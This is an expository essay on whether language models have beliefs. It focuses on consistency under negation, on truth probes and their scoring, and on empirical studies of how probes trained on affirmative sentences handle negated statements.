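# Consistency under negation as a condition for attributing beliefs to language models

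## What it means to ask whether a language model believes something

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether these programs believe anything, even in the undemanding sense of the word that philosophers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case, such as that they have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. One way to approach the question is to look at negation. A believer who accepts a statement should, it seems, reject its negation, but language models' answers don't always show that pattern, and neither do the tools researchers use to read the models' internal activity.

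To test for consistency under negation, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, negated statements from an existing list of scientific facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A classifier, a small program that sorts inputs into categories, can label each sentence true or false based on a model's internal activity while the model processes it. The labels are inconsistent if the classifier marks both a sentence and its negation true.

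The model may have no view about the earth's orbit, or it may have one while the classifier responds to something else, such as the fact that "earth", "orbit" and "sun" tend to occur together. The two verdicts alone don't settle which explanation is right. To work out what would, we need to know what the classifier has access to.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

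Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann use the example "Mike Trout plays for the". When the model computes the activation for "plays", it can use "Mike", "Trout" and "plays" in the layer below, but not "for" or "the". After the final layer, the model uses the last token's activation to assign a probability to every possible next token. A good model gives "Angels", Trout's baseball team, a high probability. To write longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the input and repeats the computation.

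The model gets good at this through training. In pre-training, an algorithm shows the model the beginning of a passage and slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next more probable. In post-training, developers use example dialogues and people's ratings of the model's replies to adjust the weights again and turn the model into an assistant.

Some critics think that a system that only predicts text cannot have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood because it only predicts sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. An investor may care only about profit, but her beliefs about companies help her make one. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text, since much of what people write is true. This reply seems right,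 but it shows only that such a system could have beliefs. Whether a given model has them is largely an empirical question, as Levinstein and Herrmann conclude.

### Probes and their scores

The classifier in the opening case is a truth probe, a small, separate model that takes only the language model's activations as input, not the sentence itself, and predicts whether the sentence is true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim she is considering.

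To train a probe, researchers collect sentences that they can confidently label true or false, run each one through the language model and record an activation. The probe turns that activation into a number between 0 and 1, and an algorithm adjusts the probe until its numbers come close to the labels. The language model itself does not change. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the simplest common design, a linear probe:

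p = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training sentences, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true sentences lie further along this direction than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

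Most researchers have the probe read the activation at the end of the sentence, because information only flows forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. At the word "The" in "The earth is round", the model has not yet processed anything about the earth. At the last token it has had access to the whole sentence, so if it computes a judgement about the sentence at all, that is a sensible place to look. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it made little difference whether the probe read the full stop or the word before it. Choosing the layer is harder. Levinstein and Herrmann picked late layers, reasoning that a model would have to process grammar and word meaning before it could evaluate a claim.

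Researchers score a probe on sentences it has not seen, because a probe that has only memorised its training sentences is useless. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose method Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt, also tested their probes on a topic left out of training. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, training the probes on five and testing them on the sixth.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of sentences the probe classifies correctly. The probe classifies a sentence as "true" if the number it outputs is above a cut-off, usually 0.5. If half the test sentences are true, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

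AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher number than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 means that every true sentence ranks above every false one, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means that every false sentence ranks above every true one. A score of 0 differs from guessing because the probe has picked up something that lines up exactly with truth on those sentences, but in reverse. Poulis and colleagues report scores near 0 in the early layers of a model when they apply probes trained on affirmative sentences to negated ones.

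A probe can have low accuracy and a perfect AUROC. For example, a probe might give two true sentences 0.9 and 0.8, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5 it marks all four true, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because both true sentences score higher than both false ones. The same could be happening in the opening case. If the probe gave "The earth orbits the sun" 0.95 and its negation 0.6, it would mark both sentences true despite ranking them correctly. The two numbers would still be inconsistent as degrees of belief, because they add up to more than 1.

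### What a belief is about, and how strong it is

A probe receives activations that come from sentences, but on the standard philosophical view, beliefs are attitudes to propositions, which are what sentences express. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions*, an English speaker who would say "The earth is round" and a German speaker who would say "Die Erde ist rund" believe the same thing.

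Negation can reverse what a sentence expresses with only a small change in wording, while a larger change can leave the meaning the same. "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" look very similar but contradict each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, are worded differently but describe the same situation. In both cases, a measure of belief should depend on the proposition expressed. One that depends on the wording may still do very well on a list of plain affirmative sentences, because such a list can't reveal the difference.

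Beliefs also come in degrees, which many formal theories represent as credences, although in everyday talk people either believe something or they don't. On the usual scale, described in *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), 0 is certainty that a proposition is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether full belief is just a high credence or a separate kind of state.

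The probability that a model assigns to the next token runs from 0 to 1, as a credence does, but it measures how likely that token is to come next in the text. After "New Orleans is in", a high probability for "Louisiana" means that this word is a likely continuation. "The" and "a" are possible continuations too, and the probability they take up is not evidence against New Orleans being in Louisiana.

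The other is the output of a probe. Levinstein and Herrmann explain the problem with a story about a stock forecaster whose uncle's predictions are always wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing them. His forecasts depend only on his uncle's opinions but differ from those opinions, which still lead the uncle to buy the wrong stocks. Similarly, a probe is trained only to match the labels, so even a very accurate one may output something that plays no part in how the model produces its text.

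### Three claims that come apart

Evidence about a model's beliefs comes from its activations and its answers. A researcher can collect answers by asking the model whether a statement is true or false and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "True" and "False".

People's behavior is good evidence of what they believe. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot collect the dollar, and that it is unclear why it would want to. Post-training also rewards answers that people like, and these need not report anything internal. Herrmann and Levinstein had chat models in mind, and a model that carries out long tasks with software tools gives researchers more behavior to interpret. The internal evidence, however, is unusually good for any language model,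 because researchers can record every activation, change one, and run the same computation again, which nobody can do with a human brain.

Discussions of this topic often conflate three separate claims: that the model has a belief about the earth's orbit, that this probe detects the belief, and that this answer expresses it.

An experiment from November 2026 shows how much these can differ. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested several language models on 748 true and 748 false negated sentences, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". One of the models was Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which Laubrock examined before and after post-training. The table gives the results before post-training. The last two are approximate AUROC values, converted from the unit Laubrock uses.

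| How Laubrock tested Apertus on the negated sentences | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated sentences | 1 |
| Probe trained on affirmative sentences only | about 0.16 |
| The model's own answers | about 0.27 |

So the activations contained enough information to separate every true sentence from every false one. Neither the probe trained on affirmative sentences nor the model's own answers showed this. The model answered "False" to nearly everything, and when it did favor some sentences over others, it mostly favored the wrong ones. After the first stage of post-training, its answers were perfect or nearly perfect, while the probe trained on negated sentences scored the same as before.

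*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) repeats the standard caution that a probe's high accuracy shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, not that the model uses it. Before post-training, Apertus evidently did not use the information in its answers, so it would be premature to say that it believed the right things all along and merely failed to express them. Conversely, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of probes that look for a model's final answer while it is still reasoning, does not treat the failure of probes that never trained properly as evidence that the information was missing.

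The probe that marks both sentences about the earth true is evidence that the model has no belief about the earth's orbit only if the probe would have read such a belief. Without that premise, the contradictory verdicts count only against the combined claim that the model has a consistent belief about the orbit and that this probe reads it. They don't show which part of that claim to reject. Contradictory answers leave the same question open, because they may be poor expressions of whatever the model takes to be true.

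Such failures still bear on whether models have beliefs. If probes of many designs, at every layer, and questions in many wordings all gave contradictory results, it would be hard to keep attributing the contradictions to the methods of measurement. How hard depends on what a belief is. Interpretationism holds that to have beliefs is to behave, overall, in a way that is best understood by attributing beliefs. Representationalism holds that to have a belief is to have an internal representation that plays the right causal role. An interpretationist will therefore care most about what the model does across many situations, and a representationalist about what its activations contain and what they cause.

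No theory of belief is generally accepted, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, and applying any of them to machines is controversial. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories that require anything from a little internal structure to a lot, and finds that almost all of them suggest that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini are more cautious, and think language models might count as believers on more theories than thermostats and chess computers did, if their capacity to represent things is complex enough.

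Researchers who work on AI honesty can't easily wait for philosophers to settle this. A lie, on a common definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector for language models needs some account of what the model believes. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, call that notion "murky". As a working substitute, they use what the model consistently answers in its ordinary role as an assistant, when it has no incentive to lie. Testing a detector raises the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a test needs examples that researchers can confidently label honest or deceptive, and that these labels depend on claims about the model's beliefs and goals. The probe from the opening case couldn't supply the labels, because it would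 classify the model as honest whichever of the two sentences about the earth the model asserted.

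## What consistency under negation requires

A probe that marks both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true is inconsistent by any standard. A model might instead reject both sentences, or a probe might give them scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Whether these results count as failures depends on which consistency requirement we use.

### Five versions of the requirement

Write p for a statement and not-p for its negation. Going roughly from weak to strong, consistency under negation could mean that:

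1. The subject has attitudes to negated statements at all.
2. The subject does not believe both p and not-p.
3. If the subject believes either p or not-p, it rejects the other.
4. The subject's credences satisfy Cr(p) + Cr(not-p) = 1.
5. A probe's scores for the two sentences sum to about 1.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a representation of belief to be "rich", which partly means that it includes attitudes to negated statements. If a technique measures belief in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", they want it to work on the two sentences joined by "and" as well. This requirement rules out very little, since a subject that believed every sentence, including contradictions, would meet it.

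The ban on believing both p and not-p mirrors the law of non-contradiction, which means that at most one of p and not-p is true. Suber points out in *Non-Contradiction and Excluded Middle* that people often confuse this law with excluded middle, which means that at least one of them is true. Excluded middle has no obvious counterpart for beliefs, since nobody has to believe either that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or that it isn't.

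Requiring someone who believes p to reject not-p goes a little further than requiring them not to believe both. Someone might believe p and have no attitude to not-p, perhaps because the question never came up in that form.

The credence version also covers people who are unsure. Suppose someone's credence is 0.7 that a claim has support and 0.6 that it doesn't. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses these numbers to illustrate the classic argument that anyone who acts on such credences can end up with a guaranteed loss. She should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim has support, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.30 and gets back $1, whether or not the claim has support. If her credences summed to less than 1, she would lose money by selling both tickets instead.

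To apply this to a language model's answers, we need to turn probabilities of tokens into credences. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose this definition:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability that the model gives to ways of assenting, such as "yes" or "sure", after the question "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for ways of dissenting. Dividing as(p) by as(p) + ds(p) excludes replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. The credences in p and not-p need not sum to 1, because the model answers a separate question about each. If it gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.2 when asked about p, its credence in p is 0.75. If it gives each word 0.3 when asked about not-p, its credence in not-p is 0.5, and the two credences sum to 1.25.

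The requirement on probe scores applies directly to the probe and only indirectly to the model. If a probe measured credences perfectly, its scores for a statement and its negation would sum to 1 exactly when the model's credences did. Real probes are noisy, so the sum only has to be close to 1. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a set of consistency tests for models that return probabilities instead of text, allows a deviation of 0.05. A model that gives 0.80 to "Does the customer ask for a refund?" and 0.25 to the negated question just passes.

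### Reading pairs of scores

In the table, p is a true statement, and a score above 0.5 counts as acceptance.

| Score for p | Score for not-p | Sum | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Consistent and correct |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Consistent but wrong |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Accepts both sentences |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Consistent, but there may be no opinion to read |

A person who thinks the sun goes around the earth would assign 0.1 to "The earth goes around the sun" and 0.9 to its negation. An inverted probe would produce the same pair from a model that represents the astronomy correctly. Consistency under negation cannot distinguish these cases, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the sum of each pair as far from 1 as it was. A sum of 1 stays at 1, and a sum of 1.8 becomes 0.2.

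The pair (0.5, 0.5) could come from a subject who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced, from one who has never considered the matter, or from an instrument that ignores its input. Feng included a reference model of the last kind, which gives every possible answer to a question equal probability. It scored 89.4 out of 100 on all 50 consistency checks, while the 21 real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Its accuracy was at chance, so a consistency score means little without an accuracy score.

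The choice between versions also matters in practice, because a researcher who reports only one measure can make the same system look better or worse. If a sentence and its negation score 0.55 and 0.52, the sum is only 0.07 away from 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the system counts as accepting both. If they score 0.95 and 0.45, the sum is 0.4 away from 1, but only the first score is above the cut-off.

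Averages can hide failures completely. Take two pairs, (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). Their sums are 1.8 and 0.2, which average exactly 1, although each pair misses by 0.8. The remedy is to drop the sign of each error before averaging:

mean violation = average of |s + n − 1|

where s is the score for a statement and n the score for its negation. Li and colleagues used this measure on 480 pairs of questions about short texts. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, with Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model that they asked to write its probabilities out. With signs kept, the two systems had the same average error, +0.054. Without signs, Jev's was 0.064 and Qwen's was 0.122. Jev's errors were mostly a slight lean towards "yes". Qwen's went in both directions, and it accepted both sentences in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10.

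### Four roles for the requirement

Even with a version fixed, a failed test can mean quite different things, because people use the requirement for four different purposes.

Some philosophers treat consistency as part of what belief is. Donald Davidson and David Lewis, for example, held that a subject needs a largely coherent set of attitudes to have any beliefs. The strictest version of this idea would mean that nobody ever believes both p and not-p, even if they seem to.

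Others treat consistency as a norm, which believers ought to meet but sometimes break. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an irrational subject, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from an arational one, such as a toaster, to which the norm doesn't apply. They consider a language model that has only had pre-training arational. Its task is to model its training text, which contains contradictions, so a model that did this well would contradict itself too. Humans learn from a world without contradictions. The norm does apply to a model that developers have also trained to be truthful, they argue, because its internal states have acquired the function of being true. On their view, then, Apertus was not irrational when it answered "False" to nearly every negated sentence before post-training.

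This argument is weakest where it infers what a model's internal states are for from what developers trained the model to do. If a model tracks truth in order to predict text, as Levinstein and Herrmann think it might, the states that track truth would work less well if they were inconsistent. Hofweber and colleagues reply that such states would still perform their function if they were false but useful for prediction. That seems right about the goal of pre-training, but it is less clear that this goal determines the function of every state that serves it.

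Consistency can't strictly be both a condition that every believer meets and a norm that some believers break. Worsnip keeps most of both ideas in *What is (in)coherence?*. On his account, people can hold contradictory beliefs, typically because they never consider them together. But believing p involves being disposed to give up p or not-p under "full transparency", when a person consciously knows that they have both beliefs and no self-deception or mental fragmentation interferes. Someone who calmly affirmed both under those conditions would not really believe both.

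Researchers usually test a language model on a sentence and its negation in separate runs, and the model carries no memory from one run to the next. A contradiction across the two runs is like a person's contradiction on two different days, which Worsnip's account allows. A better test would show the model both answers and check whether it retracts one. Li and colleagues tried something slightly similar with Jev by sending all the questions about a text in one request, and its mean violation stayed at 0.064. That isn't strong evidence about belief, since Jev's architecture is not public and it may process each question separately.

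Consistency can also serve as evidence for belief without being part of its definition. A single failure then lowers confidence in the attribution but doesn't refute it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, takes consistent answers across related questions as a sign that a model holds a belief firmly. Larger models passed its consistency checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to decisions. It infers an underlying state from a model's responses to different prompts and checks how coherently the model behaves, in settings that include kidney-disease screening and the party game Werewolf. It concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do, at least in those settings.

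Finally, researchers can use consistency to check how well they are measuring. If a thermometer shows 20 degrees Celsius and 90 degrees Fahrenheit at the same time, the thermometer is faulty. Li and colleagues also measured Qwen in a second way, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token. On the same 480 pairs, it now rejected both sentences 196 times and accepted both 4 times, whereas its written probabilities had leaned towards accepting both. The weights and the questions were the same, so at least part of the inconsistency came from how the researchers read the answers, as they also conclude.

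### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein use consistency in several of these roles. They propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a language model is enough like a belief to be called one.

Accuracy requires that most of what we decode is true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. We attribute beliefs partly to explain why the model succeeds, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, not on a claim such as "humans have free will". On settled facts, truth largely coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

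Coherence requires logical consistency, or credences that obey the laws of probability, at least approximately. It also requires richness and the same verdict on different wordings of a claim.

Uniformity requires that one way of reading the representation work for all subjects. A representation would not meet this requirement if true sentences about cities lay in one direction in activation space and true sentences about numbers lay in the opposite direction. The standard is explicitly practical, because researchers want to read beliefs on subjects they did not use to train the probe.

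The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money. If researchers push the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity and the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, that is evidence that it relied on the representation.

They give three reasons for including coherence. First, decision theory and formal epistemology define credences over statements together with their negations and combinations, and require those credences to obey the laws of probability. Second, if a technique finds that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, we want to be able to infer that the model strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. Third, coherence lets us understand the model as having roughly one view of the world. If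 it seemed to believe "Seven is larger than two" but not "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", which follows from the first, we wouldn't know what to say it believed.

The argument from theory is the weakest, because the theories describe how rational credences should be, and a subject can have beliefs without being rational. Herrmann and Levinstein partly anticipate this objection by pointing to the model's success, which approximately rational credences would help to explain. The measurement argument is much stronger, but it supports coherence only as a standard for techniques that measure beliefs. A technique that fails this standard is unreliable whether or not the model has beliefs.

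Coherence is not sufficient for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties satisfy it, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. A probe that tracked Western opinion would assign opposite labels to a statement and its negation whenever most Westerners believed one of the two. This is a serious problem for contrast-consistent search, which relies mainly on consistency to train a probe.

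Perfect coherence is not necessary either. Herrmann and Levinstein say that all four of their standards come in degrees, and that humans are only coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. An all-or-nothing test would also exclude nearly everything. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked probe outputs against four coherence inequalities, allowing only for rounding error. At most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four inequalities in any combination of model and subject area, so the study also measures how far each case lies from coherence. How close is close enough is still a matter of judgement, even after a 2026 study tested models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards.

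### When a failed test is not a contradiction

All of this assumes that the second sentence really is the negation of the first. Inserting "not" doesn't guarantee that.

Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. They are contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false, like "He is happy" and "He is sad", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contradiction. A model that accepts both of these is still inconsistent, but one that rejects both may not be, because a person can be neither happy nor sad. A model's credences in two contraries should therefore sum to at most 1.

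In ordinary English, a sentence and its apparent negation are often contraries, which means that they can't both be true but can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) discusses "Mammals don't lay eggs", which people usually understand as a claim about mammals in general, not just a denial that mammals lay eggs. Someone who knows about the platypus might reasonably reject both "Mammals lay eggs" and "Mammals don't lay eggs". Lists of simple facts are likely to contain many general sentences like this, so test designers need to check each one.

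The position of "not" also matters. "All the boys didn't leave" can mean that none of them left or that some of them stayed. If half the boys left, then "All the boys left" is false, and so is "All the boys didn't leave" on the first reading. "Not all the boys left" avoids this problem because it has only the second meaning.

A sentence and its negation can also depend on the same assumption. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that "Kepler died in misery" and "Kepler did not die in misery" both presuppose that the name "Kepler" refers to someone. Philosophers disagree about how to treat "The king of France is bald", given that France has no king. Peter Strawson held that the question of whether the sentence or its negation is true doesn't arise. Bertrand Russell thought that the sentence was false and its negation ambiguous. He took the negation to be false if it means that France has a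 king who isn't bald, and true if it means only that there is no bald king of France. Respected philosophers have therefore defended views on which a model could reasonably reject both sentences. Vague words cause similar trouble, since people often agree that a borderline case is neither bald nor not bald.

Some probes allow for this. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses one with three outputs, for true, false and neither. If such a probe gave each of the two sentences about the king 0.6 for "neither" and 0.2 for "true", the two "true" scores would sum to only 0.4 without any inconsistency.

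Negated reports of belief are also ambiguous. "I don't think it will rain" usually conveys that the speaker thinks it won't rain, but its literal meaning also fits someone who is undecided or has never considered the question. A researcher who reads a model's "I don't think that p" as belief in not-p may therefore record a belief the model doesn't have, while always reading it literally will miss some beliefs in not-p.

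Denying a sentence is also different from asserting its negation. Someone who answers "We don't like coffee, we love it" is objecting to the word "like", not claiming to dislike coffee. And a negated sentence can occur without anybody denying anything, as in "If the train isn't late, we'll be home by six". For a language model, answering "False" to p and answering "True" to not-p are two separate behaviors, and the test is meant to check whether they go together. If a researcher counts the first as the second, the model passes automatically.

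The wording of the questions needs the same care. Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?", because English speakers can hear the shorter form as a leading question. In one dataset, they also renamed the labels "yes", "no" and "maybe" to "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive", to avoid asking a model whether the label was not "no".

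## Truth probes tested on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes, described in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), on sentences that almost never contained a negation. The sentences were statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They generated some of the statements from tables of reference data and others with ChatGPT, whose output they checked by hand. Each topic had at least 876 statements, about half of them true.

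Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it could learn more complicated rules than a linear probe. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they applied it to two Meta models with 32 layers each, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and tried five layers from the 16th to the last. Their tests on topics left out of training can't show whether the probe depends on sentences being affirmative, because nearly all the sentences on every topic were affirmative.

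### Levinstein and Herrmann's test

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers. They added 10,000 statements about capital cities, trained ten probes for each topic and layer, and kept the best. Accuracy on affirmative statements about a topic left out of training ranged from .694 for chemical elements to .973 for capitals. Accuracy on capitals was high partly because those statements overlap with the ones about cities.

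They then negated some of the statements about science and companies. About half of the resulting sentences were true, so chance accuracy was about .5. At first they trained the probes only on affirmative statements about other topics. Later they added the affirmative versions of the test sentences, along with negated sentences from the other topic. For example, the training data for a later probe tested on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" included "The earth orbits the sun", labelled true, and 550 negated statements about companies.

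| Accuracy of the probes | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts, affirmative | .826 | .821 | .810 |
| Science facts, negated | .408 | .373 | .373 |
| Science facts, negated, after the added training | .526 | .568 | .601 |
| Companies, affirmative | .722 | .766 | .742 |
| Companies, negated | .555 | .460 | .431 |
| Companies, negated, after the added training | .567 | .629 | .596 |

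Before the added training, five of the six results on negated sentences were worse than guessing, perhaps because the probes ignored "not". A probe that did so would give each negated sentence the same verdict as the original, so it would be right about the negation exactly when it was wrong about the original. At layer 56, where accuracy on the original facts was .821, its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 1 − .821 = .179 (only about, because Levinstein and Herrmann negated only some of the facts). The actual accuracy was .373, which is between that figure and guessing.

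Very different probes could produce that figure. A probe would score about .37 if it ignored "not" in 40% of the sentences and guessed on the rest, or if it ignored "not" in 70% and handled the rest as well as affirmative sentences. For companies, ignoring "not" would give about .234 at the same layer, but the probes scored .460. Guessing on 550 sentences would score between about .46 and .54 in 95% of cases, so the companies result is barely distinguishable from chance. The evidence that the probes systematically got negated sentences backwards comes mainly from the science facts.

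The added training helped surprisingly little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found some feature that correlated with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth. That seems right for those probes. The small improvement from added training is less informative, because the 550 negated sentences made up only about 3% of the roughly 16,600 in the training set, so mistakes on them added little to the total error that training was reducing.

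### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to that of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may then label a cow on sand as a camel. A truth probe could similarly learn any property that sorts its training sentences the way truth does. The properties they suggest include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", "true and can be easily verified online", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community".

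However, detecting the property "true and contains no negation" can't fully explain the score of .373. A probe that detected it would label every negated sentence false, which is correct for the half that are false, so it would score about .5. To score below chance, a probe has to label false negated sentences true more often than it labels true ones true.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a probe could detect "close association" instead of truth. Such a probe would give a high score both to "The city of Beijing is in China" and to its negation, because Beijing and China are closely associated. A probe that detected how probable the model finds a sentence would go wrong in much the same way. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country. Across statements of this kind, Marks and Tegmark found that the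 probability the model gave to a sentence correlated with its truth at .85 for affirmative sentences and −.63 for negated ones. For statements about what Spanish words mean, the correlations were .95 and −.89.

They also trained probes to distinguish probable text from improbable text, without truth labels. These were accurate on some of the affirmative statements but did worse than chance on sets where true sentences tended to be improbable. Ordinary truth probes for the two larger models in the study generally did well across the test sets, so these probes must have detected something beyond probability.

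Marks and Tegmark addressed this by training a probe on statements together with their opposites. If half the training sentences say that a city is in a country and half say that it isn't, the association between city and country no longer predicts the label. Adding negated city statements raised the probes' average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. The recovery was much clearer than Levinstein and Herrmann saw. But the two studies also differed in their models, layers, probes and datasets, so the balance of the training set may not be the only reason.

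The same problem can arise without the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated in the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separated in the same direction. Training on both kinds of comparison improved the probes' accuracy even on unrelated subjects. In the two larger models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on affirmative statements about Spanish words.

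Adding opposite statements to a probe's training data did not always produce a direction with more effect on the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along a probe's direction to see whether the model would then label false statements about Spanish words as true. A score of 0 meant no change, and a score of 1 meant the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one simple kind of probe scored .77 when trained on affirmative statements about cities and .85 when negated ones were added. When the same kind of probe was trained on "larger than" statements, adding their opposites lowered the score from .71 to .26, which Marks and Tegmark call surprising.

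### Whether the fault lies in the probe or the model

In 2025, two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions about where the failure comes from. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They repeated this for eight Llama models:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negations |
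|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, with and without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with and without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models, not in the probes. Their best evidence is that the outcome depended far more on the model than on the probe. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the choice among the four kinds of probe made almost no difference. To check that a probe could not produce the distinction by itself, they also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. The probes then scored an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 on one topic, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

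A probe counted as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, so a probe at 0.51 would pass despite being barely better than guessing. Success on all six topics therefore does not mean that a probe classified statements and their negations oppositely. A failure could be anything from guessing to ranking every false statement above every true one.

Bao and colleagues also tested each model only at the layer where true and false statements separated most clearly. In Llama-2-7B, the separation peaked clearly for only one topic, the Spanish words, so a probe may have had little to transfer on the others. The choice of layer matters in stronger models too. Poulis and colleagues found the early-layer inversion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4 to 10, but the probes recovered in the middle layers, so whether that model looks consistent depends on which layer is probed.

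In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) automatically negated Azaria and Mitchell's statements and trained new probes on the negated versions instead of reusing the old ones. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's type separated true from false negated statements about as well as on the original statements. Haller and colleagues infer that the underlying representations are robust to negation and that the earlier failures came from the trained probes.

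The two experiments are compatible because they measure different things. Bao and colleagues tested whether affirmative and negated sentences share a code for truth, and Haller and colleagues tested whether information about truth is present at all. A model could have a different usable code for each kind of sentence. It would then fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, but this would not show that it takes both a statement and its negation to be true.

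Neither experiment is decisive even on its own question. A probe trained only on negated sentences could learn that closely associated words mean "false", and so do very well even if the model had never combined the association with the word "not". The same doubt applies to the perfect score of Laubrock's probe on Apertus. Failed transfer also does not prove that a shared code is missing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about several kinds of truth and lying. Probes trained on one kind sometimes did very badly on others, with an AUROC as low as about 0.28, yet a probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them.

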